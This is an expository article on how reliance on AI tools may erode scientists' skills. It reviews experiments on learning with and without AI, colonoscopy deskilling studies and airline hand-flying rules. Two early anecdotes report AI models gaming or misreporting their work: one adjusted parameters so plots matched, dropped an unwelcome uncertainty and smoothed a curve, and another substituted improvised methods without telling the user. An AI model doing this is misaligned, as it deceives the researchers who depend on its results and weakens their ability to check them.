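# Proposals for preserving human scientific competence alongside AI tools

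## Scientific competence and how AI tools could erode it

Scientific competence is the set of skills a researcher needs to produce findings and judge whether findings are right. Most scientists acquire it slowly, by running experiments, writing analysis code, and tracking down the mistakes behind wrong answers. AI tools now do a large part of that work. Some scientists worry that their colleagues will lose these skills and that students will never gain them, until few people can judge what the tools produce. The proposed remedies range from compulsory practice without AI to paid groups of reserve experts.

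A biostatistician with a medical degree describes a small instance of the problem in an essay for Boston University. As an intern at a pharmaceutical company in the summer of 2026, the biostatistician used AI tools to build a pipeline (a chain of programs) that finds published papers, screens them and extracts their summary statistics. The results looked good at first, but about an hour later the intern found wrong statistics, missing results and identifiers that pointed to the wrong papers, none of which the model's own quality control had caught. In places the model had also skipped established methods and used ones it put together from a web search, without telling the user. The intern could recognize these problems after serving as lead statistician on more than thirty cardiology studies, but had no training in software engineering. The manager and colleagues were computational biologists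 with little background in Python development, so the team spot-checked the output and didn't review the code.

A spot check finds common faults but will usually miss a bug that drops one paper in two hundred or appears only when a table has an odd layout. Only someone who has written such software will look for bugs like these.

*Vibe physics* (March 2026) describes how the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz used only text prompts to have Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 carry out a calculation in quantum field theory that he was confident he could do himself. After three days he had a 20-page draft with professional-looking equations and plots. When he read it, he found that the model had been adjusting parameters to make plots match. In a later plot, it had left out an uncertainty that came out too large and had smoothed the curve. Worse, the central formula, on which every later result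 depended, had been taken unmodified from a different physical system. Schwartz missed this at first and needed hours to confirm it. He caught the error because he knew what such a formula should contain and which cross-checks physicists in his field normally run.

### What checking a result draws on

Scientific competence covers several abilities that research groups tend to treat together. Manual technique includes tasks such as preparing a sample or aligning a laser. Calculation and coding turn theory or measurements into numbers. Experimental design means deciding what question to study, whether the data are enough to answer it, and what would make the answer wrong. Researchers also have to spot anomalies, often noticing that a curve looks wrong before knowing why, and judge which results are credible and safe to build on.

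Checking a machine's result takes anomaly-spotting and judgement, which in practice depend on the other skills. Schwartz's suspicion of a stray logarithm came from calculation. Design matters just as much. Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026), in *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, point out that a polished automated analysis can hide test data that leaked into the training data, or a result that somebody picked because it came out best. A person who has never planned an evaluation is unlikely to check for either problem. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, give an example from battery research that involves manual technique. Some measurements of how well a solid conducts ions reflect the shape of the sample and reveal little about the material. Someone who has never mounted such a sample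 would see a good number and miss the problem.

Much of scientific competence is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and can't fully put into writing. Bisht and colleagues take this idea from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Experienced researchers can recognise a result that looks too clean without being able to fully explain how. They also know which reagents vary between suppliers and which published protocols need unwritten adjustments. Journals mostly print conclusions, so neither a student who only reads papers nor a model trained on them gains much of this knowledge.

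Tacit knowledge matters most when a strange result might be real. In 1982 Dan Shechtman saw a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which the accepted theory of crystals ruled out. Colleagues were hostile for years, and he did not receive the Nobel Prize until 2011. To keep believing a result like that, a researcher needs good reason to think it is not an artifact of the sample or the instrument, and that reason comes largely from experimental technique.

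Some proposals emphasize newer skills. *Recalibrating academic expertise in the age of generative AI* (2026) proposes teaching researchers "AI meta-skills": strategic direction, critical discernment and systematic calibration. This seems sensible but incomplete, because discernment also depends on being able to reason about the subject oneself. *AI In Dental Education* defines the critical appraisal of an AI output as testing it against clinical evidence, professional guidelines and the clinician's own independent reasoning. A clinician who has never reasoned through a similar case can test the output only against the evidence and the guidelines.

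### The validator's dilemma

Scientists must check machine results, but relying on machines weakens the skills they need to do so. This problem, the validator's dilemma, is older than AI research tools. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). An experienced operator moves a process to a new level in a few smooth steps, while a novice makes it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert may have become a novice again after a long time monitoring an automated process. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and it develops only through use and feedback. Yet the operator has to take over when something has gone wrong, which requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later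 generations could not be expected to have.

Bainbridge's harsher criticism is that monitoring an automated system is "an impossible task". A company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure the computer is doing it properly. The operator can't follow the computer's decisions as fast as it makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable.

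Anthropic (2025) found the same worry among its own staff and called it the "paradox of supervision". In August 2025 the company surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. One worried less about losing skills than about no longer being able to use AI safely on important work. Another said they were "for sure atrophying" but weren't troubled by it, because they thought the skills could come back if needed. The participants work for the company that makes the tool, and their answers were not anonymous. They also described how skilled they felt, which is weaker evidence than a test.

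One option is to have AI models check each other's work. In December 2025, Schwartz had GPT and Gemini check Claude's calculations and took agreement among the three as a good sign, but he still found a few places where all three had missed terms. Newer models may do better, but someone still has to be able to find errors that the models share.

Formal verification is another way out of the dilemma, and it works well where it is available. Bisht and colleagues note that a proof assistant (software that checks mathematical proofs step by step) either accepts a proof or returns a detailed error within seconds. Trying to synthesise a new material can take months, and then someone has to interpret the outcome. The dilemma is therefore much milder in mathematics than in the laboratory sciences.

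### Losing a skill, never gaining it, and learning it wrong

The competence at stake is unassisted skill, meaning what a person can do, and how well, without the AI tool. Medical writers distinguish three ways it can go wrong. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with introducing the three together.

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use, and the decline over time is called skill decay. In *Don’t 'never-skill' yourself with AI*, Kucharski admits to something close to this. He used to make plots by adapting his own templates in Python or R, but now mostly asks an AI for them, "with no real improvement in my own skill".

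Never-skilling is the failure to acquire a skill because a tool did the work during training. Delegating work to AI can help a professor but deprive a student of practice. Schwartz observes that the routine fitting and plotting he handed to Claude is one of the main ways graduate students learn, though he also calls delegating it a welcome relief. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* discusses academics who use AI systems as "proxy graduate students". Doctoral training is one of the main ways a discipline replaces its practitioners, so a field that stops giving students routine work may later run short of people who can supervise that work. Salatino and colleagues make a similar prediction, though they describe their list of risks as a deliberately exaggerated upper bound.

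Mis-skilling is learning a wrong method or belief by accepting a tool's errors. An intern who knew less statistics might have mistaken the model's improvised method for the standard one and carried it into the next project. Experienced people are also at risk. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* notes that expertise is uneven within one person's practice, so an experienced clinician can be close to a novice with an unfamiliar presentation. The intern, similarly, was an expert in cardiology statistics but a beginner in software.

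These differences affect the remedy. A deskilled scientist can refresh old skills, while a never-skilled one has to learn them from the beginning. A mis-skilled scientist may feel competent, so more practice without correction would entrench the error.

*Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes learned skills from basic cognitive abilities such as working memory and selective attention. Cash and colleagues expect that cognitive offloading, or handing mental work to an outside aid, will harm whichever skills people hand over completely, and they cite early studies of students and physicians that suggest this. They are more hopeful about the basic abilities, because people who train on cognitive tasks improve at those tasks and little else, which suggests that the underlying abilities are hard to change. This is only partly reassuring, since abilities that are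 hard to improve are not necessarily hard to weaken, and Cash and colleagues leave open what decades of offloading, or offloading in early childhood, might do.

There is still little data on whether AI tools erode skills. In a US survey covered by Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?*, 77% of physicians worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI, but the survey did not measure whether they had lost any. A writer in the medical journal JMIR cautions that few data exist on the three risks and that reports often seem to contradict each other.

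### Performance and learning

Never-skilling is hard to notice because the work can look fine. In Ergosphere's *The machines are fine. I'm worried about us* (2026), an astrophysicist imagines two doctoral students, Alice and Bob, with year-long projects of equal difficulty. Alice reads the papers and debugs her code herself, while Bob gives the reading, coding, debugging and writing to an AI agent. Each publishes one solid paper, and their supervisor can't tell their weekly updates apart. But without the agent, Bob has only the skills of a first-year student who hasn't started.

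Alice and Bob are invented, but the gap between them is a standard topic in psychology. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) uses "performance" for what a teacher can measure while someone is still acquiring a skill, and "learning" for long-term retention or transfer to new tasks. Applied to AI, performance is what researchers produce with the tool's help, and learning is what they can still do without it. A teacher has to infer learning from performance, which *Desirable Difficulties Perspective on Learning* (2016) calls "an unreliable index" of learning. Universities and funders mostly count performance. The Transmitter's *Betting blind on AI and the scientific mind* cites a study in which researchers who adopted language models posted a third to a half more papers. That increase does not show whether the science was good, and it is even weaker evidence of what the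 researchers learned.

Performance and learning can even move in opposite directions. Psychologists use the term "desirable difficulties" for practice conditions that make learning feel slower and harder but leave it more durable and flexible. Examples include spacing out study sessions, mixing topics instead of finishing them one at a time, varying how the material appears, giving feedback only occasionally, and using tests in place of presentations. An AI assistant that always answers immediately removes several of these difficulties.

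Bjork and Bjork (2011) stress the word "desirable" in "desirable difficulties" because many difficulties teach nothing. Schwartz was glad to be rid of missing libraries and clashing Python versions, and it is hard to see what physics he lost. The Ergosphere essay argues, however, that the boring parts of research are hard to separate from the important ones, and that a student may find out only years later which afternoon of debugging taught something fundamental. Both observations seem right, so a supervisor has to guess which chores to keep. The psychologists' list of desirable difficulties is based largely on memory and classroom tasks, so it only partly helps with a research project. Cash and colleagues also expect the effect on skill to depend on whether a student submits the AI's answer or asks only for a hint about how to begin.

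### What AI does in research in late 2026

AI systems now take part in nearly every stage of research. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026), a survey from August, describes programs that predict protein structures, agents that plan and run whole computational studies, and "self-driving laboratories" that choose, carry out and analyse physical experiments within a set domain. Schwartz finished his paper in two weeks in December 2025, and estimated that the same project with a graduate student would have taken one to two years. Anthropic (2026) describes a case from early 2026 in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 simplified expressions that physicists had worked out by hand for how small numbers of gluons (the particles that carry the strong nuclear force) scatter. The model then conjectured a formula for any number of gluons, and a second version of it proved the formula in about 12 hours.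 Models have kept improving since. King considers human scientists still better at tacit experimental understanding and at recognising which questions are important.

### Seven proposed remedies

Some proposals help people gain a skill and some help them keep it, while others measure it, store it or apply it to actual results. Two go back at least to Bainbridge, who suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, if managers found that laughable, practice on a simulator.

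| Remedy | What it involves | Part of the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Required unassisted practice | Working scientists regularly do some tasks without AI, much as pilots fly some stretches by hand | Keeping skill |
| Simulation training | People work through invented cases, some with planted errors to find | Gaining and keeping skill, especially skill at checking |
| Hands-on curricula | Students do experiments, calculations and coding themselves before or alongside AI use | Gaining skill |
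| AI assistants that teach | The tool gives hints and questions and holds back the finished answer | Gaining skill |
| Competence checks | Qualified people take periodic tests of whether they can still do the work | Measuring skill |
| Reserve pools | Institutions pay a group of experts to keep a skill alive that routine work no longer needs | Storing skill |
| Adversarial validation teams | An independent group sets out to find what is wrong with a result | Using skill to check results |

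## Experiments on skill with and without AI

All seven remedies assume that people who work with AI become less able to work without it. Researchers have tested this assumption on school pupils, students, programmers and a few groups of professionals. Their results conflict, partly because the tasks and the participants' reasons to learn differed between studies. The studies of experienced professionals are well known, but they provide limited evidence.

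### Taking the tool away

A useful experiment on this question has two stages. Researchers first randomly assign people to work with or without AI, then test everyone without it. Scores from the first stage measure performance, and only scores from the second measure unassisted skill.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, uses symbols to separate performance with a tool from skill without it. Y is what a person produces with the tool. K₀ is what the person can do alone beforehand, and K₁ is what the person can do alone afterwards, including on new problems and after a delay. The change in skill is ΔK = K₁ − K₀, and a tool can raise Y while ΔK stays at zero or turns negative. Fan adds Z for the kind of help the researchers provide, such as full answers or hints, and A for the parts of the thinking that the person does. Researchers can assign Z randomly but can't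 assign A, because some people will click through hints without thinking and others will check every line of a full answer.

Because random assignment makes the groups similar on average at the start, many experiments compare only final scores and don't measure initial skill (K₀). A lower score in the AI group then means that its members learned less during the session, not that they lost skill they already had. Most experiments on learners therefore provide evidence about never-skilling. Testing for deskilling requires participants who already have the skill.

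Researchers often report the gap between groups in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.2 SD moves a student from the middle of the class to about the 58th percentile.

### Pupils, students and programmers who learned less

In 2025 Bastani and colleagues reported a trial with about a thousand pupils in Turkish high-school mathematics classes. According to Fan, pupils who practised with a plain GPT-4 chatbot scored 48% higher on the practice problems than pupils with no AI, but 17% lower on a later exam taken without the chatbot. Another group used the same model, instructed to give hints and withhold solutions. Their practice scores rose by 127%, and the researchers detected no loss on the exam.

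The hints seem to have prevented most of the harm, though a small loss may have gone undetected. Practice scores were a poor guide to exam performance. Pupils who had more than doubled their practice scores did about as well in the exam as pupils who'd had no help, and the plain-chatbot group did better in practice than the group that later beat it in the exam.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a much smaller trial at Anthropic with 52 software developers, who had to complete a basic task using an unfamiliar programming library. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. Scientific American reports that the AI group averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, while the others averaged 67%. The 17-point gap is a quarter of the other group's score, which makes it a larger relative loss than the 17% in the Turkish trial. The AI group did particularly badly on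 questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill a person would need to check a machine's work. Fan notes that the AI group didn't finish significantly faster. With about 26 people in each group, the true gap could be much smaller or larger.

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, also tested whether people give up sooner after using AI. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments, two on fractions and one on reading comprehension. In the first, participants worked through twelve increasingly difficult fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with each problem and its solution, so they could get the answer just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who'd had the assistant solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while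 the control group solved 74% and skipped 11%. There was no penalty for wrong answers, so a skip is a reasonable sign that the person had stopped trying.

Liu and colleagues identified a flaw in their first experiment. They had excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems. This removed 43 people from the control group but only 6 from the AI group, where the assistant could help weak participants solve enough problems to stay in. The second experiment instead screened people with a short pretest, and it gave the control group a sidebar too, showing solutions they had already seen. The AI group solved 71% of the final problems and the control group 77%, a difference of 0.20 SD, down from 0.45 SD in the first experiment. The difference in skipping, 10% against 7%, could easily be due to chance. At least for fractions, the finding about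 skill has replicated better than the finding about persistence.

The control group had fifteen minutes of practice with corrections, which the AI group mostly lacked. That difference is enough to explain the six-point gap. Calling this result deskilling would overstate it, because nobody loses their grasp of fractions in fifteen minutes.

Those tests came within minutes of the work, but Barcaui (2025) waited 45 days before giving 120 undergraduates a surprise test. According to Fan, students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower than those who had studied in the traditional way, so forgetting had not evened out the two groups' scores.

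*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) measured skill both before and after participants had access to AI help. In the experiment, 124 adults solved logic puzzles over three periods. Only in the middle period could some of them buy AI help, paying a small amount per request at either a high or a low price, assigned at random. All three groups improved. Between the first and last periods, people with no AI gained 1.95 correctly placed objects a minute, people with expensive help gained 1.66, and people with cheap help gained 1.32. One would expect this order if easy help displaces practice. But the difference between the no-AI and cheap-help groups was statistically significant only by a lenient test, and final accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

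Wu and colleagues also tried to predict each person's final unassisted performance from their performance in the middle period. The predictions were too high for people who had used the AI and slightly too low for everyone else. A supervisor who judges a student by AI-assisted work is likewise likely to overestimate how well the student would do without AI.

### A trial in which AI helped

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or CRISPR gene editing and write an essay on the topic. Half could use ChatGPT. Everyone then took a five-question test with no help, and the AI group scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 SD) above the control group's 56.3%. A week later, the students took a longer, unannounced test,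 and the AI group still scored 3.9 points (0.21 SD) higher.

More students in the AI group broke the rules during the first test, and excluding those who admitted it cuts the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules a week later, so the second result doesn't have this problem, but the statistical evidence for it is weaker. If AI had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in fifteen.

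Contractor and Reyes pooled 14 other randomized experiments that ended in an unassisted test and also found an average gain, of 0.19 SD (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.29). The studies of the Turkish pupils, the 52 developers and the fraction problems are among the more negative in the literature. But the pool mixes plain chatbots with tools meant for teaching, such as the Guided Learning feature of Google's Gemini, which one trial used in mathematics lessons in Sierra Leone. Its average is therefore not an estimate of the effect of the kind of assistant a scientist uses while working.

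Time partly explains why AI helped at Middlebury and hurt elsewhere. Students in both groups used nearly all of their 35 minutes, and those with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. Outside a laboratory, many people use AI to finish early. Contractor and Reyes say their result doesn't imply that widespread AI use will raise learning.

The type of test probably also matters. A good explanation helps people answer five questions on how CRISPR works, and ChatGPT gives good explanations. People mostly learn to add fractions and debug code by practice. Scientific competence involves both kinds of learning, but the skills needed to catch errors seem more like debugging.

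Motive is the third difference and may matter most for research. The Middlebury students knew a test was coming and earned lottery tickets for correct answers. Liu and colleagues paid their participants the same regardless of their answers and did not warn them that they would lose the assistant.

Contractor and Reyes have a small model of this, which is worth setting out (with simpler letters than theirs). A student puts effort r into reading and searching and effort w into writing. Both produce knowledge, K = a·r + b·w. The quality of the essay depends on the writing and on what the student knows, Q = w + c·K. The student values each unit of knowledge at v and each unit of essay quality at q, and effort costs (r² + w²)/2m, so each extra bit of effort costs more than the last. A student who chooses r and w to get the most value for the least effort ends up, without AI, with

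K = m·v·(a² + b²) + m·q·[b + c·(a² + b²)]

The first term is what students learn because they want to know the subject, and the second is what they learn only because a good essay requires it. Once AI writes the essay, the student's effort no longer affects its quality, so the second term disappears. AI can also act as a tutor, which raises a, the amount that each unit of reading teaches, and so enlarges the first term. A student with a high v can therefore learn more with AI than without it. In the model, a student who cares only about the grade has v = 0 and now learns nothing.

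The model also describes a good deal of research if "essay" is replaced with "paper". Scientists who only wanted the publication used to learn the method anyway, because there was no other way to get the result. Many scientists care about their subject, which offers some protection, but fewer care about every technique a project needs.

### Asking for answers and asking for explanations

In several of these studies, people who used AI for explanations kept up, while those who took answers from it fell behind. In Shen and Tamkin's study, developers who asked for explanations still learned the library, while those who handed over the coding or debugging scored far lower. In the second fraction experiment, the 61% of the AI group who said they had mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had wanted hints or clarifications. At Middlebury, students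 who had ChatGPT do the work for them handed in much better essays than the control group, but had no advantage when they wrote alone a week later.

These results don't prove that asking for explanations protects a skill, because participants chose how to use the tool. Someone who asks why code works is probably more curious than average, or already a better programmer, and might have done well anyway.

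The fraction data contain a neat demonstration of the problem. In the second experiment 37 people in the AI group said they hadn't used the assistant, and the chat logs largely bear them out. They solved 89% of the final problems. The control group, who had also worked alone, solved 77%. The assistant can't explain that difference, since almost none of these people had touched it. Presumably people who ignore an offered shortcut are keener or better at fractions to begin with. The pretest found no significant difference between the groups, but it consisted of three easy problems. (With 37 people, some of the gap may be luck.)

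Hints may have harmed the people who asked for them, even though their 76% was level with the control group. If people who ask for hints are abler than average, they might have scored 80% or more by working alone.

The numbers at Middlebury are even smaller. About 70 students used AI, and Contractor and Reyes class 9% of them as having simply had it do the work, so the conclusion about this group rests on about six people.

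Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign some people to be steered toward a particular way of using the same tool. Contractor and Reyes found six such experiments, which used methods such as hint-only prompts, written guidance or compulsory note-taking. The steered group scored between 0.13 and 0.78 SD higher on later tests in four of them, and steering made no clear difference in the other two. These results give decent support to the advice, but the researchers still had to guess how people actually used the tool (A in Fan's terms), because only the steering (Z) was randomly assigned.

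Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, looked for the same split outside the laboratory by following 10,419 people who practised on Codeforces, a competitive-programming site, between 2018 and 2025. The site doesn't record AI use, so Yao inferred it from a pattern that an assistant would plausibly leave: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem, and fewer quick retries to fix bugs. After ChatGPT's release, users who showed this pattern one standard deviation more strongly gained about 18 fewer rating points, roughly 6% of the average gain.

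Some Codeforces users also compete in the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, which ban AI and supervise their finalists in person. Yao found no clear penalty among these users. Among those who had started in the AI era and reached the collegiate contest, a bigger shift toward the pattern was associated with higher team scores, though the evidence is borderline. Yao suggests that AI-free qualifying rounds screen out people who use AI as a substitute for practice, but not those who practise with it.

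That's plausible, but there are reasons to doubt it. People also solve more problems at the first attempt as they get better at programming. The shift in practice didn't clearly coincide with the release of either GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. And a 6% slower gain in skill is modest, well short of a collapse.

### Doctors and other professionals

Experienced professionals can show deskilling because they already have the skill. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves.

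*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found at least one in 22.4% of colonoscopies done without AI, a relative drop of about a fifth.

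The comparison of "before" and "after" was not randomised, however, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 procedures in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study has no data on withdrawal time, the minutes a doctor spends looking while drawing the instrument back out. With nearly twice as many procedures to do in the same number of weeks, doctors may have spent less time looking in each one. Detection rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest, as would be expected if those early rates were unusually high by chance.

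In the study's second period, doctors using the AI found adenomas in 25.3% of procedures, slightly below the earlier rate of 28.4% without AI. Yet a randomized trial of the same device had found that it raised detection by about 20%. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the tool's benefit because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at finding adenomas without AI. But if patients in the second period had fewer adenomas, or doctors had less time, detection would have fallen both with and without AI, regardless of skill. The drop from 28.4% to 25.3% could also be due to chance, and the study can't determine which explanation is right.

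In June 2026, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues reported no deskilling in a Norwegian trial. Their paper, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, covers 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors before AI was introduced, while it was in use, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori, of the University of Oslo, is also an author of the Polish paper. The table compares the experienced doctors in the two studies. An odds ratio of 1 means the odds of finding something did not change, and a lower value means they fell.

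| | Poland (Budzyń and colleagues) | Norway (Pedersen and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 19 | 6 (plus 7 inexperienced) |
| What counted as a find | At least one adenoma or cancer | At least one polyp of 5 mm or more, with size judged by eye |
| When doctors worked unassisted | On AI-free days, while using AI on other days | After the AI had gone |
| Rate before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
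| Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) | 0.69 (0.53–0.89) | 0.93 (0.76–1.12) |

The Norwegian result does not clearly contradict the Polish one, because the two confidence intervals overlap between 0.76 and 0.89. An odds ratio of 0.8, for instance, fits both studies and would mean a fall from 28% to about 24%, which would matter to patients. The difference between the two estimates is about 1.8 times its standard error, slightly below the usual threshold for statistical significance. Only the Polish ratio is adjusted for patients' age and sex, but the unadjusted Polish ratio is almost the same, at 0.70.

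The two studies also measured different things. In Poland the number of advanced adenomas, those closest to becoming cancer, stayed the same, so the doctors seem to have missed mostly less dangerous growths. Some of those would be smaller than 5 mm, which the Norwegian measure excludes. The timing also differed, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days throughout the study. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that this may cause a temporary slackening that fades once the tool is gone.

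If they're right, the problem is a lapse of attention that recovers in a few weeks, which needs a much simpler remedy than a lost skill. It would also be harder to notice, since a doctor or scientist who never stops using the tool never gets the weeks needed to recover.

The seven inexperienced Norwegian doctors are a closer match for students. Their detection rate was 31.9% before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% afterwards. After adjusting for differences between the doctors but not between their patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change from the first phase to the last, which they count as evidence against deskilling. But the doctors were on average 17 months further into the study by the last phase, and that much practice would be expected to improve their detection. Without a comparison group that never had AI, the lack of a significant change could mean that the tool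 had no effect on their skill or that it slowed their learning. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

A longer study by Okumura and colleagues raises the same difficulty. It followed doctors for three years after an AI tool arrived and found that their detection without it did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary, calls this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues respond that doctors may improve over three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review from October, counts only the Polish study as direct evidence on clinicians' unassisted skill and grades it as an early signal. That grade seems right, though the review omits the Norwegian trial, which had appeared in June.

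Evidence from other professions is patchier. Autor and colleagues (2026) gave practising patent lawyers an AI drafting tool for three months, then set them a task without it. According to Yao, senior lawyers who'd had the tool did better than seniors who hadn't. Juniors showed no average gain, but more of them did either well or badly than in the control group, which may mean that some had learned from the tool while others had let it do the work. Yao also describes a call-centre study in which staff who had used an AI assistant handled chats faster during its outages than before they had it, though by then they also had more experience.

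The clearest account of outright forgetting involves automation without AI. Tapani Rinta-Kahila, an information-systems researcher, studied accountants who had relied on an automated system for more than a decade, much longer than any AI study has lasted. He told Scientific American that when they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

### How far this reaches scientists

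No known experiment of this kind has tested working scientists or doctoral students. The closest large trial, *Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (2026), randomly selected manuscripts from more than 31,000 across 150 fields and sent their authors AI-written feedback. It shows that large randomized trials on scientists are possible, but it measured revisions to the papers and later adoption, and did not test what the scientists could do without AI.

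Testing skill with and without AI matters most for doctoral students, because their research is also their training. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) distinguishes choosing which task to hand over from choosing how much control to keep, and suggests that skill may depend on both. So far, the literature on PhD researchers records how they use AI and what worries them, but contains no measurements of their skill.

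Fan calls the wider problem the "stock–formation gap". AI companies can analyse millions of conversations, but most of these come from skilled people drawing on a stock of knowledge they already have, and the logs include no tests. Experiments do test whether people are forming new skills, but those Fan reviews have at most about a thousand participants. For general-purpose assistants, Fan found no study of meaningful size that links a person's record of AI use to their later unassisted performance. Fan concludes that nobody can yet say whether AI is eroding skill across a whole population.

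One partial exception is the data from a learning platform with built-in tests, which cover 3.2 million interactions. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could do. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised tests. The data are observational, and other things changed over those years, but it is hard to explain this divergence without supposing that students were relying on AI.

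The quality of the literature is another limit. Fan cites a review of 56 studies in which only 21% had enough participants to meet a minimum standard, and a meta-analysis in mathematics education that found signs of substantial publication bias, meaning that studies with striking results were more likely to be published.

Some of the findings should carry over to research. A biologist who has to learn a new analysis package quickly is in much the same position as Shen and Tamkin's developers, and will probably understand it less well if an assistant writes the code. Fan points out that skill is specific to a subject, so a professor can be an expert in one technique and a learner in another. The colonoscopy results are relevant to work such as scanning microscope images for anything unusual, where attention matters as much as knowledge.

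Other parts of scientific competence, such as judging whether a result is credible, are far from anything these experiments tested. That judgment takes years to learn and has no standard test, and the experiments on learners mostly lasted between 15 minutes and a few months. Participants in the fraction and essay experiments typed questions to GPT-5 or GPT-4o and got answers. Current agents can carry out a whole analysis, which leaves far less for the person to do than any of these participants did. If skill depends on doing the thinking, the experiments probably understate the harm to somebody who delegates everything, but no trial has tested this.

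Almost no experiments have tested mis-skilling directly. In the fraction experiments the assistant had the correct solutions in advance, and in the logic puzzles its help was always right, so participants could not learn a wrong method from it. Real assistants make mistakes, and for scientists the important question is whether heavy users still catch them.

A study of radiologists comes closer to that question. As Sánchez describes it, Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Expertise helped a good deal, but even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a real product's would be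 (12 of 40 cases), and the experiment didn't examine whether using AI had weakened anyone's skill. Still, the results support the premise behind the validator's dilemma, that people who are better at the task are better at catching a machine's mistakes.

Fan proposes closing the gap by asking people to share their usage records, randomly assigning whether their assistant gives answers, hints or feedback, and later testing them without the assistant. A graduate school could do this over one term with a single technique, such as fitting a standard model or interpreting a kind of spectrum. The final test could include some results with known errors. A trial long enough to measure scientific judgement would be much harder to run, because few doctoral students would agree to give up AI for three years.

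## How airlines keep pilots able to fly by hand

Airline pilots have worked with automation for decades, and regulators have had to decide how much manual flying practice to require. On a modern airliner, the autopilot can fly the plane from shortly after take-off until landing, but pilots still have to take over when the automation fails. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a regional aviation safety group for the Americas, gives data from three large airlines whose pilots flew by hand for less than five minutes of an average flight.

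Pilots flying "by hand" may still use varying amounts of automation. The autopilot moves the controls. If a pilot switches it off but leaves the flight director on, a computer still works out each turn and climb and displays cues for the pilot to follow. An autothrottle can keep setting the engine power. The flight management computer stores the route, tracks the aircraft's position and starts each new leg at the right moment. Flying on "raw data" means turning off both the autopilot and the flight director and working from the basic instruments.

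### Required manoeuvres and voluntary practice

US airlines must train their pilots in a fixed list of manoeuvres flown by hand. Section 121.423 of the federal aviation regulations, headed *Pilots* in the eCFR (the government's online edition of its rules), lists five:

- slow flight
- flying without reliable airspeed readings
- an instrument departure and arrival
- recovery from an upset, when the aircraft has got into an unsafe attitude or speed
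- recovery from a bounced landing

Pilots must also practise recovering from a full stall with an instructor. They do all this in a full flight simulator and repeat it every 24 months, or every 36 for the bounced landing. Appendices E and F to the same regulations add further manoeuvres to training and proficiency checks, such as a take-off with a simulated engine failure. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, published the new training rule in 2013 and gave airlines until 2019 to comply.

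Hand-flying on ordinary flights is voluntary. The FAA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2013), a one-page safety alert, reported an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload was low. A second alert, *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), encouraged pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand from time to time, and potentially an entire flight. *Flightpath Management* (2022), FAA advisory circular AC 120-123, repeats this advice in more detail and states that it does not have the force of law.

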